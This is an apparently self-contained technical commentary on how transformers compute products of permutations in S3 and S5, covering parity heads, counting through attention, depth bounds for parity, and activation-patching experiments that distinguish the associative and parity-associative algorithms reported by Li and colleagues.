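Parity heads have a more basic difficulty. Suppose a head attends only to odd actions and fetches the same vector $v$ from each. Its weights add up to 1, so it outputs $v$ whether there is one odd action or fifty. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) describes the same problem in a network that has to count the cells of one colour in a grid, where $d$ cells each get a weight of $1/d$ and the weights always add up to 1. Fetching a different vector for each of the three odd permutations in S3 does not help, because the average then depends on their proportions, not their number.

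Li and colleagues do not trace the circuit that leads from the parity heads to the parity of the state. The calculation that follows shows how such a head could pass on a count, and is not a finding about their networks. Suppose that one reference token, such as the first position, always gets some of the attention. Let its attention score be 0, let each odd action have score $a$, and let the even actions score so low that they get no weight. With $m$ odd actions, the reference token's share of the attention is

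$$r(m)=\frac{1}{1+m\,e^{a}}.$$

For $a=0$, the shares are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If the head reads something other than $v$ from the reference token, its output changes with each additional odd action, and the feedforward block can apply a zigzag function with unevenly spaced bends. If the reference token is the first action, $m$ counts only the later odd actions, and the head must also read whether the first action is odd.

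Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, described this use of a neutral position. They trained small transformers to report how often each token occurs in a sequence. With a start token, a one-layer, one-head network reached 100% accuracy. Without it, two-head networks averaged 99.9% and one-head networks 91.9%. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, found that in a network that had learned the same task on ten-token sequences, the attention weight on the start token varied with the count. Training can therefore find the reference-token trick, at least for small counts.

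Telling larger counts apart requires a well-chosen $a$. A random sequence of 100 actions has about 50 odd ones. With $a=0$, the reference token's share of attention changes by only 0.0004 between 50 and 51 odd actions. If the reference token gets fifty times the weight of an odd action, the share changes by 0.005, about thirteen times as much. A parity head that counts well over long sequences should therefore attend heavily to the reference token, which an attention map would show.

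The even actions can also act as a reference. Suppose each odd action gets $\Gamma$ times the weight of an even one. By a formula of Zhu and Chiang, the odd actions' share among $n$ actions is then

$$\frac{m\Gamma}{n-m+m\Gamma}.$$

For $n=100$, going from 50 to 51 odd actions raises the share of attention on odd actions by 0.01 when $\Gamma=1$, but by only 0.0004 when $\Gamma=100$. Zhu and Chiang prove that the difference in this share between the two middle counts is largest when the head weights odd and even actions equally. Weighting odd actions much more heavily therefore makes counting harder unless there is a separate reference token, which is a reason to doubt that the parity heads do the counting alone.

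The network could also use position to recover $m$, the number of odd actions. If it stored each position in a separate coordinate, the head would output $1/m$ in the coordinates of the odd actions and 0 elsewhere, which reveals $m$. Fetching only the position number would not be enough, because the head would then output the average position of the odd actions, which is usually near the middle of the sequence regardless of $m$. GPT-2's first layer can fetch positions because the model adds a position code to each token's vector. Pythia's first layer cannot, because its rotary embeddings affect the attention scores but not what a head fetches.

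Even when the count is recoverable, the feedforward block has to undo the division. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (*When Can Transformers Count to n?*, 2024) study a head that attends only to copies of one token, so the network receives a quantity proportional to 1 over the count. They prove that inverting this quantity accurately enough to tell the counts apart requires a width that grows linearly with sequence length. The width needed for the zigzag grows at the same rate.

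### How many layers parity needs

A one-layer transformer can compute parity at any fixed length if it is wide enough, but *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that no single one-layer transformer can do so at every length. The proof uses average sensitivity, the average number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped. The parity of $n$ bits has average sensitivity $n$, because every flip changes the answer, while the average sensitivity of a fixed one-layer transformer grows no faster than $\sqrt n$ times a power of $\log n$.

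Other results measure how large a single layer must be to compute parity. Hsu (2026), in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, shows that if attention followed by a rational function (a ratio of two polynomials) computes the parity of $n$ bits, the number of heads times the degree of that function must be at least $n/4$. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) shows that $k$ heads can compute the parity of $k$ bits but not of $k+1$.

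With a second layer, the network no longer has to grow. Chiang and Cholak's design replaces the zigzag with a lookup. In the first layer, every position computes the total number of 1s and checks whether its own position number equals that total. In the second layer, one head attends more to odd positions and another to even ones, and the difference between their outputs shows whether the matching position is odd or even. The design was correct on all the strings they tested, up to length 1,000. But its output signal shrinks as $1/n^2$, so at length 100 it gives the right answer a probability of at most about 0.50005. Layer normalization, which rescales the vectors, can fix this. The design also needs position codes that depend on the total length, and it does not work with a causal mask, because the total is not available to a position before the end of the sequence.

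An earlier design by two of the same researchers as the sensitivity proof, *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025), has three layers and removes the dependence on length, but it still needs every position to see the whole input. Kozachinskiy and colleagues' new construction works with a causal mask and without layer normalization, and takes four layers. At its core are three attention steps:

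- A head gives each 0 only $\alpha/n$ of the weight of a 1, where $\alpha$ is a small constant. It behaves like a parity head for which the 0s together form a faint reference token, and the share of attention on the 1s depends on their number $m$.
- The last position uses this share to set its attention weights over positions, and averages the tenth powers of the position numbers. This magnifies small differences between counts by a factor of about $n^{10}$.
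- The magnified number steers attention to position $m$, where a position code gives 1 if $m$ is even and −1 if it is odd.

These steps work only if the string contains at least one 1 and the 1s make up a small enough fraction of it. The remaining layer therefore splits the input into a fixed number of interleaved strings, and separate heads compute the parity of each string in parallel. The network then has to combine these parities, as it does with the results from the local parity heads.

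This construction needs high numerical precision. Its position codes reach $10^{20}$ at position 100 and overflow 32-bit arithmetic at about position 7,100. Rounding causes problems earlier. In the first step, the shares for $m$ and $m+1$ differ by about $\alpha/m^2$, so 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven digits, can distinguish neighbouring counts only up to a few thousand 1s at best. The simpler reference-token head has a similar limit. With $a=0$ and the 16-bit format that Li and colleagues used for their largest models, some neighbouring counts round to the same share once the number of odd actions reaches about 180.

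Neither limit matters much at 100 actions, but no fixed-depth design avoids the problem. He et al. note that a transformer with fixed-precision numbers belongs to AC0, the class of constant-depth circuits without threshold gates, which cannot compute parity at every length. Combining parities in pairs up a tree would avoid large counts, but it would take about $\log_2 n$ layers, so a PAA model could no longer finish computing parity in its early layers.

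## How the rest of the permutation is computed once parity is known

Knowing a state's parity leaves three candidates in S3 and 60 in S5. To pick the right one, a PAA model also needs the parity complement, which is whatever information identifies the state when combined with its parity. The proposed method finds the complement with a scan much like the associative algorithm's. However, this scan multiplies complements instead of whole permutations, and the complement of a product can't be computed from the complements of its factors alone.

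### Two registers

Li and colleagues describe the PAA by splitting the vector at each position into two registers, $\epsilon$ for parity and $\kappa$ for the complement:

$$h_{t,l}=(\epsilon_{t,l},\kappa_{t,l}).$$

At the start, $\epsilon$ at position $t$ already holds the parity of the state $s_t$, and $\kappa$ holds the action $a_t$. (A real network needs a few layers to find the parity, which the pseudocode leaves out.) Each later layer copies $\epsilon$ unchanged. The other register goes through the same rounds as in the AA, but with complements in place of whole products:

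$$\kappa_{t,l}=\text{comp}(\kappa_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1}\;\kappa_{t,\,l-1}).$$

The pseudocode does not define the function comp. Li and colleagues call it "deliberately vague" because networks from different training runs seem to represent the complement differently. They also call the learned mechanism brittle and suggest it may rely on heuristics or memorization, which would fit PAA models' poorer accuracy on long sequences.

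### Why complements need parity

The algebra of S3 gives a possible definition of comp, though nobody has shown that trained networks use it. Let $r$ be the rotation 231 and $f$ the swap 213. The form used earlier, with the rotations first and the swap last, is then $r^cf^p$, where $c$ is 0, 1 or 2 and $p$ is the parity. So $c$ can serve as the complement, and it sorts the six elements into three clusters, each with one even and one odd member.

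| Cluster $c$ | Even ($p=0$) | Odd ($p=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 123 | 213 |
| 1 | 231 | 132 |
| 2 | 312 | 321 |

Since moving a rotation past a swap reverses it, the product of two elements is

$$(c_1,p_1)(c_2,p_2)=\left(c_1+(-1)^{p_1}c_2 \bmod 3,\;\; p_1+p_2 \bmod 2\right).$$

The parity of a product depends only on the parities of its factors, but its cluster depends on both the factors' clusters and the parity of the left factor. For example, 231 is even and 132 is odd, and both are in cluster 1. Following 231 with 231 gives 312, in cluster 2, while following 132 with 231 gives 213, in cluster 0. Both products combine cluster 1 with cluster 1, so a network can't compute the resulting cluster from the factors' clusters alone.

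For permutations of three or five objects, no choice of complement makes the complement of a product depend only on the complements of its factors. Suppose one did, and let $g$ be the odd permutation with the same complement as the identity. Replacing the identity by $g$ in a product would then never change the product's complement, so for any even $x$, $xg$ and $gx$ would both have the complement of $x$. Both are odd, and parity and complement together identify a permutation, so $xg$ and $gx$ would be equal. But no odd permutation of three or five objects commutes with all the even ones.

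Some groups split into independent parts. To add numbers modulo 6, a network can add their parities and their remainders modulo 3 separately and then combine the two results. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can run such independent components side by side in a single layer. In S3, one component can be computed only after the other is known.

This exposes a gap in the pseudocode. In round 2, position 7 combines the complement of actions 4 and 5 with that of actions 6 and 7, which requires the parity of actions 4 and 5. However, the $\epsilon$ register at position 5 holds the parity of all the actions from 0 to 5. The network can recover the parity of actions 4 and 5 by comparing this register with $\epsilon$ at position 3, since the two differ exactly when actions 4 and 5 have an odd product, but this requires fetching from an additional position. Alternatively, $\kappa$ could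 keep the whole product of its stretch, including parity, but then the network would be running the AA with a redundant parity register.

### Finishing S3 without a scan

The constant-depth method for S3 uses the parities more directly, as signs on the rotations. Let $P_{j-1}$ be the parity of the state before action $j$, with $P_{-1}=0$. The cluster of the state at position $t$ is then

$$C_t=\sum_{j=0}^{t}(-1)^{P_{j-1}}c_j \mod 3.$$

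The table applies this to the actions 132, 231, 321 and 132, whose (cluster, parity) pairs are (1,1), (1,0), (2,1) and (1,1).

| Action | Pair | State before it | Contribution | Total mod 3 | State after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | (1,1) | even | +1 | 1 | (1,1) = 132 |
| 231 | (1,0) | odd | −1 | 0 | (0,1) = 213 |
| 321 | (2,1) | odd | −2 | 1 | (1,0) = 231 |
| 132 | (1,1) | even | +1 | 2 | (2,1) = 321 |

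The product of all four actions is (2,1), or 321. Multiplying the pairs one at a time with the rule above gives the same states as the last column. A scan instead multiplies the first two actions to get (0,1) and the last two to get (1,0), then combines the results. The left half is odd, so the 1 from the right half counts as −1, and the product is the same, (2,1).

Once each term has its sign, the terms can be added in any order. The signs account for all the ways the order of the actions affects the cluster, and they depend only on parities, which the network can compute in parallel. Position $j$ can find its sign by removing the parity of $a_j$ from that of $s_j$. An attention head can then collect the whole signed sum at once, as it does with the count of odd actions, and the feedforward block reduces the sum modulo 3.

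Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this and explain it with a car on a circular road. The car can advance some number of places in the direction it is facing, or turn around. One finds its final position by working out which way it faces at each moment, giving each move a plus or minus sign to match, and adding the signed moves. With three places on the road, the moves generate S3. Their construction takes four layers at any sequence length: one for the direction, one for the signs, one for the sum, and one to convert the result back. They need the conversion because they write later inputs on the left of a product. If later actions are written on the right, the signed sum is already the cluster.

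For 100 actions, their bound on feedforward width is 1,200 hidden units, well below Pythia-160M's 3,072. Pythia's parallel layout requires some extra depth, but five of its twelve layers would be enough.

A network that has computed parity in S3 could therefore compute the rest of the permutation at constant depth, but the trained PAA models apparently do not. Li and colleagues include a fully parallel algorithm among their candidates and find no evidence of it in any trained network. Their S3 PAA models compute parity, then use several layers to scan for information that one attention step could collect.

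Marchetti and colleagues list as an open question when training favours algebraic shortcuts of this kind over step-by-step or tree-like composition. One possible obstacle is that a single wrong prefix parity usually makes the signed sum wrong. The error gives the next action's rotations the wrong sign, which makes the final cluster wrong unless that action is in cluster 0, as only a third of the elements of S3 are. The sum may therefore help a network little until its parities are almost perfect, while a scan can already get short products right.

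### What is left in S5

The same manoeuvre works in S5, but it leaves a harder problem. Let $f$ now be the swap 21345. Every permutation of five objects is an even permutation $x$ followed by $f^p$, and the product of two of them is

$$(x_1,p_1)(x_2,p_2)=\left(x_1\,f^{p_1}x_2f^{p_1},\;\; p_1+p_2 \bmod 2\right).$$

If the left factor is odd, the even part of the right factor changes to $fx_2f$, which is the same permutation with the labels 1 and 2 exchanged. For example, 23145 sends the first object to second place, the second to third and the third to first, and it becomes 31245. This exchange of labels corresponds to changing a sign in S3.

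Once a network has computed the parity before each action, it can relabel all the actions in parallel and doesn't need parity again until the end. It then has to multiply a hundred even permutations, which is the word problem of A5. A5 has no commutative composition factors, so unless TC0 equals NC1, the network still needs a scan or something of similar depth.

Knowing parity reduces the work only modestly. The multiplication table shrinks from 14,400 entries to 3,600, but a scan that joins two stretches at a time still needs seven rounds for 100 actions. Relabelling may even require more layers, because the scan cannot begin until the parities are ready. In a PAA model they are ready around layers 2 to 5, which would use up a good part of Pythia-160M's twelve layers. This could contribute to the weaker performance of PAA models on long sequences. A network could avoid the delay by tracking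 the parity of each stretch during the scan, but it would then gain very little from computing the state's parity early.

### The shape of the complement in S3

To see how PAA models store the finished product, Li and colleagues projected vectors from the last or next-to-last layer into three dimensions. In every S3 PAA model they examined, the six states form a triangular prism. One direction separates the even states from the odd ones. In the plane perpendicular to that direction, the states fall into three clusters, each with one even and one odd member, and the two members are the same distance apart in every cluster. The pairs $(c,p)$ have this same structure, with $p$ varying along the length of the prism and $c$ varying around its triangular face.

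They describe the clusters as 60 degrees apart, which does not fit a regular triangular prism. The prism's three long edges are 120 degrees apart around its central axis, and 60 degrees is the angle at each corner of its triangular faces.

A prism is a natural shape for this group. As Marchetti and colleagues explain, the symmetries of an equilateral triangle form the same group as S3. Of its two nontrivial basic matrix representations, the smaller is parity, which sends even elements to 1 and odd ones to −1. The larger uses 2-by-2 matrices that rotate and reflect the triangle. If we mark one corner and apply each of the six symmetries, the mark lands on each corner twice, once through a rotation, which is even, and once through a reflection, which is odd. This gives three clusters in a plane, and adding a parity axis makes a prism. A mark placed away from the triangle's mirror lines would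 land in six different places, so the plane alone would identify the state. In the networks with prisms, the plane does not encode parity.

The same study gives a reason why parity might come first. Its two-layer networks learn representations with smaller matrices earlier, and this preference grows with sequence length. If each group element has its own input coordinate, the quantity that determines the order is $2^{(k-1)/2}$ times larger for parity than for the 2-by-2 matrices, where $k$ is the number of actions. This factor is about 1.4 for two actions and 11 for eight. But these networks have no attention and little depth, and many transformers trained on the same task become AA models, so the preference is not enough to explain why parity would come first in transformers.

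The prism is also limited as evidence about the scan because it comes from the end of the network, where the model must tell six complete states apart to answer. It shows that PAA models store parity and complement separately in the final state, but not that earlier layers use this format for the products of shorter stretches or combine those products by the rule for $(c,p)$.

### Do the pairs reveal a choice of generators?

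Each cluster pairs an even state with an odd state, and the pairings vary from one training run to another. Li and colleagues suggest that each pairing reflects a different choice of generators, a small set of permutations from which the network could build all the others. In their example, the clusters pair 123 with 213, 312 with 132, and 231 with 321. In each pair, putting the swap 213 in front of one member gives the other, and a rotation leads from one cluster to the next. A network with these clusters might have learned to build S3 from that swap and that rotation.

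The pairing alone is weak evidence for this, because every pairing would fit. There are only six ways to match three even states with three odd ones, and the three swaps produce all six, two each, depending on whether the swap comes before or after the even permutation. (Each pairing divides S3 into the cosets of a two-element subgroup.) A network that matched the states at random would therefore also appear to use a particular swap as a generator. The rotation is even less certain, since 231 and 312 both cycle through the same three clusters.

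All six pairings also have a simpler description.

| Partner of 123 | Partner of 231 | Partner of 312 | What the two states in each pair share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 213 | 132 | 321 | the object in third place |
| 213 | 321 | 132 | the place of object 3 |
| 132 | 321 | 213 | the object in first place |
| 132 | 213 | 321 | the place of object 1 |
| 321 | 213 | 132 | the object in second place |
| 321 | 132 | 213 | the place of object 2 |

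The example of Li and colleagues is the second row. A model with that pairing stores where object 3 is, and parity settles the order of the other two. This shows why complements need parity. Suppose that one stretch of actions moves object 3 to first place. To continue, the network needs to compute where the next stretch moves the object in first place. The complement of that next stretch records only where it moves the object in third place, so the network also needs its parity. With the clusters $c$, which record the object in third place, the network needs the parity of the earlier stretch instead.

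S3 cannot be used to distinguish between the two descriptions, because both fit all six pairings. S5 could test the generator idea. There are about $8\times10^{81}$ ways to pair its 60 even permutations with its 60 odd ones, and only 20 of these come from putting the same swap before or after every even permutation. If a trained network used one of those 20, it would be unlikely to be a coincidence.

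Li and colleagues report no such pairing for S5. They projected the next-to-last layer of a Pythia-160M PAA model onto a parity axis and two other directions, and found four clear clusters, one in the centre and three around it. The arrangement is symmetric between even and odd states, as in S3. Each cluster corresponds to one position of object 1, except that positions 4 and 5 share a cluster. States in the same cluster can differ by any rearrangement of the other four objects, not just by one swap. The idea that the network stores a particular object's position therefore carries over from S3 more directly than the idea of generators, although the S5 evidence is a plot of one model.

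The network may still distinguish positions 4 and 5 even though they share a cluster in the plot. Five points at equal distances from one another need four dimensions. If we project them onto the plane that contains three of them, the other two both land in the middle of the triangle. This would produce one central cluster with three around it, as in the plot. If this is the explanation, the central cluster should be the one that positions 4 and 5 share, and a fourth direction should separate them.

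Even with all five positions separate, parity and the position of object 1 narrow the 120 states only to 12, so the network has to store the rest in directions that the plot does not show. In Barrington's translation, a false formula leaves object 1 in place and a true one moves it, so finding object 1 is enough to evaluate the formula. Finding object 1 therefore has no constant-depth shortcut, just like finding the full permutation, unless TC0 and NC1 are the same.

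## Patching experiments that tell the mechanisms apart

Attention maps and plots of the final layer show what information a network can move and what it ends up storing, but not which of that information it uses. To find out, researchers change something inside the network and check whether the answer changes. In the standard technique, activation patching, they run the network on one input and overwrite some of its activations (the vectors it computes along the way) with activations saved from a run on another input.

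### Restoring a prefix

The eight actions of the scan example, 213, 132, 231, 132, 231, 312, 213 and 321, can serve as the clean input. Their product is 213. The corrupted input has 231 as its first action and is otherwise the same. The other seven actions happen to multiply to the identity, so the corrupted product is 231. Changing the first action always changes every state, because

$$s'_t=a'_0a_1\cdots a_t=(a'_0a_0^{-1})\,s_t$$

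and $a'_0a_0^{-1}$ is not the identity. No later action can cancel the change. The network therefore has to carry something about the first action all the way to the last position, and patching can trace the route.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the experiment as three runs. The clean run supplies the activations to save, and the corrupted run supplies an answer for comparison. In the patched run, the network receives the corrupted input again, but the experimenter overwrites some of its vectors with the saved clean ones. In prefix patching, Li and colleagues choose a single layer and overwrite its vectors at all positions from 0 up to a chosen one. The remaining layers then run normally on the mix of clean and corrupted vectors. If the answer returns to 213, the restored prefix contained everything about the first action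 that the answer still depended on.

They score each patch with the normalized logit difference. If $\hat y$ is the clean answer and $\hat y'$ the corrupted one, the logit difference of a run is $\text{LD}=\log p(\hat y)-\log p(\hat y')$, and

$$\text{NLD}=\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose the clean run gives 213 a probability of 95% and each other state 1%, while the corrupted run gives 231 95% and each other state 1%. The logit differences are $\ln 95\approx4.55$ and −4.55. If the patched run gives 60% to 213 and 20% to 231, its logit difference is $\ln 3\approx1.10$, and the score is $(1.10+4.55)/(4.55+4.55)\approx0.62$. A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean answer, and 0 means it had no effect.

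Replacing one permutation with another corrupts the input but leaves a sequence that is just as likely to occur. Another method adds random noise to the vectors of the important words. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual questions in the language model GPT-2 XL and found that noise produced peaks in the patching results two to five times as high as replacement did. They suspect that noise disrupts the network's normal operation because it gives the layers vectors unlike any that occurred in training.

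### The patterns to expect

The scores form a grid with one row per layer, the earliest at the top, and one column for each position where the restored prefix can end. Li and colleagues work out what this grid should look like for four algorithms.

A step-by-step algorithm multiplies in one more action per layer. After layer $l$, position $l$ holds the state $s_l$, and the first action can affect the final answer only through the vector at that position. Positions to its left have already passed their states on, and positions to its right still hold single actions. The restored prefix must therefore include position $l$ to recover the answer, so the successful cells form an upper triangle.

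A parallel algorithm, which is available for S3, gathers information from all positions within a fixed number of layers. Until the last position has received this information, restoring position 0 is enough to recover the correct answer. After that, the last position already holds the answer, so restoring the others has no effect. The successful cells therefore fill the top rows and the last column, a shape that Li and colleagues call an L. The signed sum described earlier would blur the L somewhat. If the replacement for the first action has a different parity, all the later rotations have the wrong sign when the network adds them, and restoring a prefix corrects only the terms in that prefix.

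In the AA, the first action has reached positions 0 to $2^l-1$ after $l$ rounds, but only one of these positions still affects the last position. With eight actions, position 7 still has to compute $(a_0a_1)(a_2a_3)(a_4a_5)(a_6a_7)$ after one round, using the pairs at positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. In the clean run these pairs are 312, 321, 123 and 231. In the corrupted run position 1 holds 321 instead, and restoring 312 there changes the final answer from 231 to 213. Restoring position 0 alone has no effect, because position 7 no longer depends on it. The position that carries the first action's effect on the answer is 3 after round 2 and 7 after round 3. To restore the answer, the restored prefix therefore has to extend to positions 0, 1, 3 and 7 after 0, 1, 2 and 3 rounds, respectively.

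The doubling is this regular only if the number of actions is a power of two. With 100 actions, the same rule moves the first action to position 1 and then 3, leaves it there for three rounds, and then moves it to 35 and finally 99. Li and colleagues describe the answer at position $t$ as depending on position $t/2$ one layer earlier and $t/4$ the layer before that. Their recurrence matches this description for eight actions, apart from rounding, but not for 100. A model whose boundary doubled smoothly on sequences of 100 actions would have to group them differently from the recurrence.

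In the PAA, the pattern depends on whether the action that replaces the first one has the same parity as the original. The parity register at each position holds the parity of all the actions up to that point. If the parities match, no register changes, so only the complement needs restoring and the boundary moves as in the AA. If they differ, the register is wrong at all eight positions. Restoring positions 0 to 6 isn't enough, because position 7 takes the parity of its answer from its own register, which is still wrong. Once the network has computed parity, full restoration therefore requires patching all eight positions.

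A shorter prefix can still restore the complement. In the clusters $c$ used earlier for S3, the clean answer 213 is odd and in cluster 0, and the corrupted answer 231 is even and in cluster 1. A network with the clean complement and the corrupted parity would answer 123, the even member of cluster 0, although neither input has that product.

The table shows how far the restored prefix must reach to recover the answer at position 7. For the PAA, the round count starts when the parities are ready.

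| Layers or rounds completed | Step-by-step | Parallel, finished in layer 2 | AA | PAA, opposite parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 (complement only: 0) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 (complement only: 1) |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 7 (complement only: 3) |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Restoring the complement alone creates a middle region in the grid with intermediate scores. If the patched network gives 95% to 123 and 1% to each of the other states, the logit difference between 213 and 231 is 0 and the score is 0.5. Now suppose that each state's logit is the sum of a part for its cluster and a part for its parity, as the prism suggests. If the clean run's logits are higher by $\alpha$ for the right cluster and by $\beta$ for the right parity, the score is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, which is 0.5 only if the two parts are equally strong.

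The score drops to 0 if the clean and corrupted answers share a cluster, as they would if the first action became 123. This happens for one in three opposite-parity replacements in S3, but only one in 60 in S5. If all replacements are equally likely and $\alpha=\beta$, the score averages 0.6 in S3 and about 0.74 in S5 over both kinds of pair. Li and colleagues instead describe the middle region as a 50% restoration of accuracy, because the patch fully corrects same-parity pairs and leaves opposite-parity pairs wrong.

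The middle region could also be less tidy, because computing a complement requires parities. In the example, restoring positions 0 and 1 after round 1 leaves the parity at position 3 corrupted. A network that used this parity to set the sign of the right half in round 3 would also get the cluster wrong and answer 312, while one that kept the parity of each stretch alongside its complement would answer 123. Answers in the middle region could therefore help show how a PAA model combines its complements.

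### Two groups of trained models

On both S3 and S5, Li and colleagues found two broad clusters of patching results. In some models, the necessary prefix grows exponentially with depth, as in the AA. Others have a similar boundary and a middle region of partial restoration, as in the PAA. No model produced the triangle or the L. Training runs that differ only in the order of the training data can fall into different clusters.

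Li and colleagues measured the standard deviation of the patterns over 200 pairs of S3 inputs and found it generally low for AA models and for both kinds of pair in PAA models. This does not measure how much models of the same type differ. Li and colleagues also give no numerical criterion for sorting models into types, so the sorting rests on how the grids look.

Separating the pairs by parity gives the most informative result. In AA models, same-parity and opposite-parity pairs give the same exponential curve, so these networks compute parity together with the rest of the state. In PAA models, same-parity pairs give the exponential curve, while opposite-parity pairs give a roughly parallel pattern. Restoring a prefix before about layers 3 to 5 produces an answer with the correct parity, and restoring it later produces the wrong parity.

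Without this split, the middle region would be weak evidence. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a logit difference can rise just because a patch damages the network. The corrupted run strongly favours the corrupted answer, so any patch that flattens the probabilities raises the logit difference. In the S3 example, a patched network that gave all six states the same probability would also score 0.5. But the same-parity pairs undergo the same kind of patch and recover the clean answer, so general damage cannot explain the difference between the two kinds of pair. Damage specific to parity remains possible, because only the opposite-parity patches leave the network with conflicting registers.

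Li and colleagues say both that the patched answers have the wrong parity and that the model has no parity information in this region. These two cases would produce different probabilities. A PAA model should put most of its probability on the clean state's partner, while a model without parity information should split it between the clean state and its partner. The normalized logit difference can be the same in both cases because it compares only the clean and corrupted answers. Counting how often the patched network gives each of the six states would distinguish them.

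Prefix patching detects when information about parity has reached the last position, which may be before the network finishes using it. Once an attention head has collected the count of odd actions, restoring the other positions no longer helps, even if the feedforward block has not yet determined whether the count is odd or even. Layers 3 to 5 are therefore where the last position stops depending on the others for parity. This is consistent with the parity heads being in the first four layers.

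Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with S3 actions written as sentences, such as "Swap positions 2 and 3." Both a pretrained Pythia-160M and one trained from scratch showed an exponential boundary, and the pretrained one also had a faint middle region. This region is harder to interpret than in the original task because some of the partial restoration could come from misaligned tokens. A swap sentence has 5 tokens and a rotation sentence has 7, so replacing a swap with a rotation changes the parity but also moves everything after it by two places. Li and colleagues acknowledge the misalignment but consider the results a good proxy. Restricting the test to pairs of equal length would remove the misalignment, but it would also remove nearly all the opposite-parity pairs, so padding the shorter sentences would be better.

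### Deleting activations

Prefix patching follows only the first action. To find which positions matter for the rest of the calculation, Li and colleagues replaced vectors with zeros in a run on the clean input. Their score for deletions is

$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\text{LD}_{\text{deleted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}}},$$

so here 0 means no effect and 1 means that the preference for the correct answer is gone. They left the last position alone when deleting suffixes, because it holds the accumulated product and overwriting it nearly always ruins the answer.

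For an exact scan over eight actions, the recurrence gives these expectations.

| Rounds completed | Other positions that position 7 still needs | Positions just before 7 that it no longer needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 6 | none |
| 1 | 1, 3, 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 to 6 |
| 3 | none | 0 to 6 |

The trained models broadly fit both columns. Deleting a suffix that ends just before the last position does less harm in later layers, and the length of the unneeded suffix grows exponentially with depth. Deleting a single position in an early layer does great harm, whichever position it is. In later layers the important positions are further apart, and in the last layers no single position matters.

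Suffix deletion is a better test of doubling than prefix patching because it counts backwards from the last position. On a sequence of 100 actions, a scan should tolerate losing 0, 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63 and then all 99 of the preceding positions, without the long pause at position 3. A step-by-step algorithm would give nearly the opposite result, because it finishes with the early positions first and needs the second-to-last position until the final step. Neither kind of deletion separates AA from PAA, since a PAA model also scans and its last position already has its parity by then.

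The gaps between important positions are the most specific part of this evidence. In any network that gradually collects information at the end of the sequence, some positions will stop mattering, but in a scan, every second position should stop mattering first, then three out of every four. Li and colleagues report that the spacing grows but don't list the positions, so their results support a hierarchy more firmly than they support repeated doubling.

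Replacing activations with zeros can distort such experiments. Heimersheim and Nanda note that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and that deletion tends to push a network further from its normal operation than patching does. In a scan, a vector of zeros is an input that the feedforward block has never multiplied, and it doesn't represent the identity permutation. It can also change the attention scores, so that a head gives some weight to a position it used to ignore. A position can therefore seem important even though the answer did not depend on its contents.

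Redundancy causes the opposite error. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that take over when another head is disabled, and cite a study in which this made up for about 70% of the loss. The overlapping trees in the AA models' attention graphs could provide such backups. If either of two positions can supply the same product, deleting one does little harm. Deleting a whole suffix is less prone to this problem because it removes all the backups within it at once.

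A harmless deletion is easier to interpret than a harmful one, because the harm may come from the zeros themselves rather than from the lost information. The LessWrong post *Training a transformer to compose one step per layer* uses this to compare two eight-layer transformers trained on products of six elements of S3. A step-by-step algorithm needs each intermediate state only up to a certain layer. Zeroing the vectors after those layers left both networks at about 100% accuracy, which shows that the zeros themselves did not break them. Zeroing the critical layer destroyed the accuracy of one network but not the other, which is evidence that only the first used the intermediate states in sequence. Li and colleagues' suffix deletions provide a similar check, but only for late layers. In early layers, where every deletion is harmful, replacing each vector with one from another random sequence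 would be a fairer test.

### Other ways to produce the patterns

Li and colleagues call their patterns "necessary, but not sufficient" for the corresponding algorithms, so the patterns can rule out an algorithm but can't confirm that a model is running it.

The exponential boundary shows how far information about the first action has travelled, but not what form it is in. After one round, position 1 in the example might hold the product 312, or it might hold the list "213, then 132" for a later layer to multiply. Restoring the vector would have the same effect in both cases. Pythia-160M's vectors have 768 coordinates, which is enough room for a few actions but not for a long list. A network could therefore postpone some of its multiplication and still show the same boundary.

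Different ways of grouping the actions are also hard to tell apart by eye. If each round joined three stretches instead of two, the first action would reach positions 2, 8 and 26 instead of 1, 3 and 7 (for sequences of a suitable length), but both curves are exponential. Twelve-layer Pythia models probably need some larger merges to handle 100 actions, so the exact positions would be more informative than the general shape.

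Two variations on prefix patching would narrow the possibilities. The first is to restore a single position instead of a whole prefix. After two rounds on eight actions, restoring position 3 alone should recover the answer, and restoring any other position before the last should do nothing. Prefix patching cannot check this, because every prefix that includes position 3 also includes positions 0, 1 and 2. The second is to change an action in the middle. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching finds only the parts of a network that deal with the difference between the two inputs. If the fifth action, $a_4$, is different, the recurrence requires the restored prefix to reach positions 4, 5, 7 and 7 after 0, 1, 2 and 3 rounds. The prefix would then have to include the last position one round earlier than when the first action changes. A network that merely moved information to the right at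 a growing speed might not show this.

The evidence for the PAA has a similar gap. The parity split shows that parity reaches the last position early and by a separate route, and that other information arrives along a boundary like a scan's. It does not show that this information is a complement that the network multiplies stretch by stretch, because learned rules for stretches of different lengths, like the heuristics Li and colleagues suspect, could produce the same grid.

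### Swapping in a product

A much stronger test would transplant the product of a stretch from one sequence into another and predict the new answer. After two rounds in the example, position 3 holds 132 and position 7 holds 231. Suppose a donor sequence's first four actions multiply to 312. If the network is multiplying stretches, inserting the donor's vector at position 3 should change the answer to 312 followed by 231, which is 123. In S5, a network that answered at random would match the prediction only 1 time in 120 on average.

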